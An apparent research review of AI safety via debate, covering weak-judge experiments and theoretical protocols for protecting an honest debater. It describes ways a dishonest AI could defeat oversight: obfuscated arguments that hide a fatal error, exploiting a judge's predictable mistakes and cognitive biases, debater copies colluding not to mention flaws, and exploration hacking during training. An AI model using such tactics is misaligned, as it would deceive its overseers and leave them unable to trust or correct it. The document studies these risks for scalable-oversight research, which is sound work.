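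Each debate was between two different models, either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, rarely knew the answers themselves. The table gives accuracy averaged over three question sets and both judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
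| Two separate cases, no exchange | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution led debate by 12.9 points, a result that Jiang and colleagues emphasise. The lead is less impressive because a judge that ignored the discussions and always sided with the better model of each pair would have been right more often than a judge using either method (last row).

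The judges also did very little to resolve disagreements. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o mini then accepted their shared answer almost every time. Accuracy depended mainly on which model changed its answer. GPT-4o switched to the correct answer in 50% of its decisions and away from it in 36%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 switched in only 46% in total. Agreement here may reflect one model's tendency to keep its answer as much as the evidence. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and acknowledge that a dishonest one could defeat both this method and debate.

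The debate results are more relevant to the gap between debaters and judge. An accuracy of 49% is no better than a coin toss between the two proposed answers. One reason may be that each debater had chosen its own answer, so the false side didn't have to argue against its belief. On the hardest questions, from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o mini was right after only 33% of the debates between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. There were just 80 such questions, but 33% is well below half.

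Weak judges also did worse with debate than with two separate cases that didn't respond to each other. Debate came out ahead in only four of twelve comparisons. Arnesen's judges did slightly better with debate than with separate cases, but they were trained on human verdicts and could rely on verified quotations. For a small model without either, five turns of argument about graduate-level science may add more confusion than information.

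The researchers also compared judges of different strengths, including GPT-4, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as debaters. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with the two stronger groups. This fits the idea that a judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit from hearing two sides. The pattern was uneven, though. When judging debates between these two models, GPT-4o mini was 14 to 16 points more accurate than Gemma on two sets of questions but ten points less accurate on Humanity's Last Exam.

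This experiment could have provided evidence about the debater gap because its debaters differed in strength. In each pair, the better model was right on about 65% of the contested questions, so on the other 35% it sincerely defended a false answer against a weaker model with the true one. However, Jiang and colleagues report accuracy only as an average over both kinds of debate.

### Stronger debaters before the same judge

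These comparisons all change the judge or the method. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a 2024 post, kept the judge and made both debaters stronger. Its questions came from MMLU-Pro, with the ten options reduced to the correct one and the most plausible wrong one. The experimenters trained the judges on 500 debates with the correct answers. For comparison, they trained "blind" judges on the same questions without debates. They then tested the judges on 1,000 new questions.

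| Debaters | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Two copies of the judge's own model | 69.8% | 77.7% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o with best-of-4 | 75.2% | 79.8% |

Here, judges made fewer mistakes when the gap between them and the stronger debaters was wider. As a judge, GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debates between copies of itself and four to six points from debates between copies of GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini got most of its benefit from debaters no stronger than itself, which suggests that a gap between judge and debaters isn't always necessary. The last change in each column is small enough to be due to chance.

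The judges' training was essential. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge did no better than the blind judge, whichever pair of models debated. Training on debates by models of mixed ability didn't work either, presumably because the judge learned to ignore the arguments.

One reader objected that a judge trained on GPT-4o's debates would naturally do best with GPT-4o, since debates by weaker models look unfamiliar to it. Accuracy would then rise with the debaters' ability even if their arguments were no more helpful. The post's author replied that training a separate judge for each debater would produce roughly the same trend. This reply doesn't address another possible explanation. The post notes that the models' training to be helpful and harmless may limit how well they argue for answers they know to be false. A judge that has seen 500 debates with the answers could learn to recognise these weaker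 arguments, and a more capable debater would make them more often because it knows more of the answers. The judge's accuracy would then be a poor guide to how it would handle a debater that lies willingly.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* paired every judge model with every debater model, and the same model argued both sides of each debate. One side spoke first, and the debate lasted three rounds. Each model received one rating as a judge and another as a debater. A correct verdict counted as a win for the judge, and a wrong one as a win for the debaters. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general capability scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers.

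On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rose with general capability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Results were similar on QuALITY, where the judge had no access to the story, so the pattern can't be due only to more capable judges knowing more of the answers, though that may have contributed on TruthfulQA. On BoolQ, neither group's ratings rose much.

The paper takes the flat line as a promising sign that a good judge could remain effective against extremely persuasive models. But in self-play only the truth advantage affects the verdicts, so the line can be flat however persuasive the models are. For example, a hypothetical weak model might have ratings of 100 on the true side and 0 on the false side, and a strong one 700 and 600. Both have a truth advantage of 100 points, so in self-play the judge is wrong 36% of the time with either model, and the line is flat. If the strong model argued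 for the false answer against the weak one, it would win 95% of the time. The paper also describes the flat line as expected, because the debaters oppose each other.

The flat line does show that more capable debaters didn't have a noticeably larger or smaller truth advantage. This is less encouraging than the trained GPT-3.5 judge's results and the 2024 tournament's self-play results, in which judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. But none of the three found that a fixed judge generally makes more mistakes when both debaters improve. The evidence that a wider gap between debaters and judge does harm comes mostly from replacing the judge with a weaker one, as with the small open models in the 2026 experiment and GPT-3.5 in the tournament's self-play debates.

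A fixed judge's errors could still rise steeply if only the false side improved. Testing this requires varying the models for the true side, the false side and the judge independently. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* varied the judge and the debaters, but used the same model for both debaters. Giving each debater its own model, and recording which one had the true answer, would allow the same design to test directly how a gap between debaters affects judges of every level.

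## Protocols meant to protect an honest side with less computing power

Few experiments have pitted a weak debater arguing for the true answer against a strong one arguing for a false answer, but theorists have worked out what an honest debater would need to win such a debate. They treat debate as a game with exact rules, called a protocol, and measure a debater's strength by how much it can compute. An honest debater defends the correct answer and follows the rules. Ideally, an honest debater of some fixed ability would beat any opponent, however strong. Under the Elo formula, no fixed ability is enough, because a dishonest debater with a large enough rating lead wins almost every debate.

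### Halving a disagreement

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a computation with 1,024 steps, and the judge has time to check only one. Alice states what the computation produced after step 512. If Bob rejects this, the dispute is in the first half; if he accepts it, the dispute is in the second half, because they still disagree about the end. Alice then states the midpoint of the disputed half, and they continue. The disputed stretch shrinks to 512 steps, then 256, and after ten halvings to a single step. Alice and Bob now agree on what came before that step but not on what came after it, so the judge carries out the step and sees who is right.

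In *recursive debate*, the debaters repeatedly split a claim into parts and pursue only one of them. This also works in ordinary language. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects to one function, then to one line that calls a software library, and finally claims that the library's documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

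The honest side must know the correct state at every midpoint, so it has to be able to carry out the whole computation. If it can, extra computing power doesn't help the liar, because a false result requires at least one false step and repeated halving leads to it. If the honest side can only guess which half is wrong, ten halvings lead it to a single false step in an average of one in 1,024 debates.

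The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs only 100 halvings, but no real debater could know the correct midpoints.

### An error that neither side can find

In 2020, *Debate update* described tests in which people debated physics problems under recursive rules. Barnes and Christiano, who wrote it, fixed several loopholes but not the one they called *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

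Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. One step is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong because he solved the problem another way, but neither he nor Alice knows which step is false. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step and sides with Alice. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, since Bob would have to guess which half contains the error about ten times in a row. If he challenged a new random step in each debate, he would need 693 debates to have an even chance of exposing the error.

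The judge can't just believe Bob when he says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which the challenged step almost always turns out to be true. The judge must therefore either accept false arguments of this kind or reject sound ones.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test can prove is not prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that it has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. A judge might learn to distrust this argument, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect it to cause trouble in practice. They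 were more worried about the physics debates, where the false arguments looked much like honest ones.

Alice can also use a recipe from formal logic to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is trivially true. If A is true, only the second is false. Alice doesn't need to know which assertion is false. She can defend each one in the same way with new statements, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false.

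Alice can therefore use this method even if she is no more capable than Bob, so the true side could lose such a debate to an equal or weaker opponent.

The physics evidence is suggestive but limited. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but according to a reply under the post, the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The method's benefit to the liar was also less clear in free-form debates, because the liar can already use ambiguity or change the subject.

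They concluded that debate can verify an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. If a conclusion fails only when at least 100 of 1,000 steps are false, then challenging one step at random has at least a 10% chance of finding an error, and 22 challenges have a 90% chance. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust. An expert may be rightly confident from long experience but unable to write out an argument a layperson could check.

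### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocols avoid hidden errors by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument. They are called *doubly-efficient debate* because both the honest debater and the judge can work within practical limits. For a computation of T steps, the honest side's work grows in proportion to T log T, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. For 1,024 steps, that is about ten times the work of the computation itself, multiplied by some constant.

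In the simplest version, Alice writes out the computation, Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Either debater or the judge can cross-examine separate copies of a debater that haven't seen the rest of the debate. The copies have to give consistent answers, which makes lying harder. With language models, a developer can create such a copy by deleting the earlier messages before asking the question.

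The theorem applies to any problem whose solution a person could verify by reading a complete explanation of reasonable length. An honest debater that can produce and check this explanation will beat any dishonest opponent, and the number of human judgements needed stays the same however long the explanation is.

This rules out Alice's argument about RSA-2048. "There is no factor below X" isn't a step a judge can check, and writing out every division would take far too long. But it also rules out correct conclusions that have no manageable written explanation. In the software example, the programming model would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

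Human judgements further complicate debate because people disagree. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of human raters would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

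Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem for this case therefore requires that if every prediction is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves no human judgements once K reaches roughly the square root of the number of steps.

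The number of judgements can be huge even when it doesn't grow. With K = 1, the published protocol requires Alice's prediction to match human opinion to within a sixth of a percentage point, and the judge would need about 20 million ratings to check this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the constants in their machine-checked proof over those in the paper, so this figure may not be final. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows but doesn't guarantee that it will be small enough to be practical.

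The protocol guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of debates against a dishonest opponent of any strength. If the debates were independent, the majority verdict from 101 of them would be correct about 98% of the time.

The 2023 paper used competing debaters because the classic methods for checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation depends on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends some of these methods to such computations. It uses a single prover, so there can be no gap in computing power between debaters.

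### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*, whose only job is to assign probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
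3. Bob assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A trusted random process draws answers to the smaller claims from Bob's probabilities. The protocol works out what these answers imply for the larger claim and compares this with Bob's earlier probability.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

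In each round, Alice receives

$$w \cdot a \cdot (m - p)$$

and Bob loses the same amount. Here *p* is Bob's earlier probability for the larger claim, and *m* is 1 if the new answers make it true and 0 if they make it false. Alice's choice *a* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight *w* grows from round to round. If Bob gave a claim 70% but his probabilities for the smaller claims imply only 40%, Alice can say "too high" and gain 0.3*w* on average.

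When the earlier 1,000-step argument is split into ten blocks of 100 steps, Bob says that exactly one block contains an error and that each block has a 90% chance of being sound. This fits his view that the conclusion is false. Alice doesn't know which block is bad either, so nine times out of ten she will pick a sound one, just as Bob estimated. She can't gain on average by calling his estimate too high or too low. The same happens with blocks of ten steps and then with single steps, and Bob wins without finding the error.

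A dishonest Bob could try the same trick against a sound argument. An honest Alice knows that every step is true, but by the last round Bob's estimate for a single step is 99.9%, so correcting it earns her very little. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if she can find a way to split her argument that is *stable*. A split has stability ρ if

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho \, \varepsilon$$

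whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In the 1,000-step argument, one randomly placed error gives each step a 0.1% chance of being wrong and certainly breaks the conclusion. If Alice presented all the steps at once, ρ would be 1,000.

By contrast, suppose that 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority requires errors in about 100 of those 400. If these errors fall at random, each of the 400 has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is only 4. ρ is also 4 for 6,000 studies split in the same proportions.

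Stability also affects how many debates a developer must run to get a useful training signal. With three rounds of ten claims each, random challenges would need around 1,000 debates to expose one hidden flaw. If ρ is 4 in every round, the new protocol needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates.

If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. The researchers consider this the safer mistake, because the protocol can't distinguish a sound unstable argument from an obfuscated one. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so the researchers suggest checking proofs with software such as Lean and leaving less exact claims to debate.

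The two protocols protect a weaker honest side to different degrees.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| What an honest Alice must do | Write out the whole argument | Know the answers to all the smaller claims and find a stable split |
| What an honest Bob must do | Check every step | Give probabilities that Alice can't improve on |
| Computing power of a dishonest Alice | Unlimited | Less than Bob's |
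| Computing power of a dishonest Bob | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The second protocol's guarantee requires the honest estimator, Bob, to have more computing power than the dishonest prover, Alice. The published bound includes a factor of *q* × 8^*q*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 128 for two claims and more than ten billion for ten. The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is reasonable only when each split produces very few claims.

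The theorem also shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. The proof builds it using the correct answers, which nobody could compute in practice. Whether training would find such a strategy is an open question.

If training reaches the intended equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε. For a 95% guarantee, ε is 1%. With a stability of 4 and three rounds, Alice can then lack the necessary knowledge on at most about one question in 25,600, and a stable argument on at most about one in 25,600. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

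### A judge with predictable mistakes

These guarantees depend on the judge getting the last step right. In the halving game, a dishonest Alice decides which step that is. She can report the correct states up to step 700, make one false step, and compute correctly from there, and the halvings will lead to the false step. Suppose the judge evaluates 99% of the 1,024 steps correctly, and Alice knows the ten or so that the judge gets wrong. If a false step at one of them would change the final answer, she can make it there and win every time.

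Voudouris, Witte and Akata study this kind of exploitation in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. They consider it crucial to test judges on the claims that a dishonest debater could steer them towards, as well as on typical ones.

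Juries help if their members make different mistakes. If three judges are each independently wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. But the majority is also wrong when all three misjudge the same step, a problem that Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models had. Mixing people with diverse models also didn't improve people's accuracy significantly more than discussion among people alone. The debaters in these tests defended assigned statements and didn't search for the judges' weak points, so a determined liar could mislead the judges more often.

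People make errors that a debater could learn to exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, some debaters used arguments designed to exploit a cognitive bias. Judges explained their verdicts in writing for 196 of the debates that included such an argument, and they sided with the debater who used it in 121 (62%). Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though there were few explanations of each type to compare.

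Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both see systematic human error as a weak point of debate, and discusses protocol changes that might partly reduce it.

### What a safety case needs from the honest side

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, combines theoretical results with experimental evidence. Such a case works only if the debater assigned to expose flaws can find them and actually points them out. Two copies of one model might both learn not to mention certain flaws, or a model might deliberately avoid trying some strategies during training (*exploration hacking*). The judge would then see no objection and wrongly take this as a sign that the answer was sound.

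*Can we trust the judge* describes one remedy from Buhl and colleagues, which is to hold Alice fixed while training Bob to find flaws in her answers. If more searching gave Bob little further advantage, that would be some evidence that he wasn't holding back. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Training a critic only to win is also risky, since critics trained on mathematics problems learned to attack correct solutions. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

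### Where the experiments depart from the theory

Experiments with language models meet few of the theorems' conditions. In most experiments, debaters exchange short arguments and the judge chooses an answer from the whole transcript. The debaters do not write out a complete argument or narrow their dispute to a single step, so a dishonest debater can win by seeming more convincing overall, without the judge checking the claim on which the answer depends.

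The theorems also assume that the honest side can solve the problem or check the full solution, which a weak model often can't. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, probably couldn't have worked out many of the official answers it defended against DeepSeek V3, so its frequent losses don't contradict the theorems.

Experimenters also can't count on the judge to check a single step correctly. Kenton and colleagues analysed wrong verdicts on logic puzzles and found that the judge's own logical errors caused most of them, often after the true side had pointed out the flaw. A recursive protocol would have led the debate to the same flaw, and the same judge would still have had to assess it.

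The prover-estimator protocol also differs in rewarding debaters according to how far a probability is off, while most experiments count or reward wins. Barnes and Christiano had found that this difference matters when a claim is uncertain. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better 98% of the time than an honest opponent who correctly puts it at 98%. Training on wins would therefore reward the overconfident debater.
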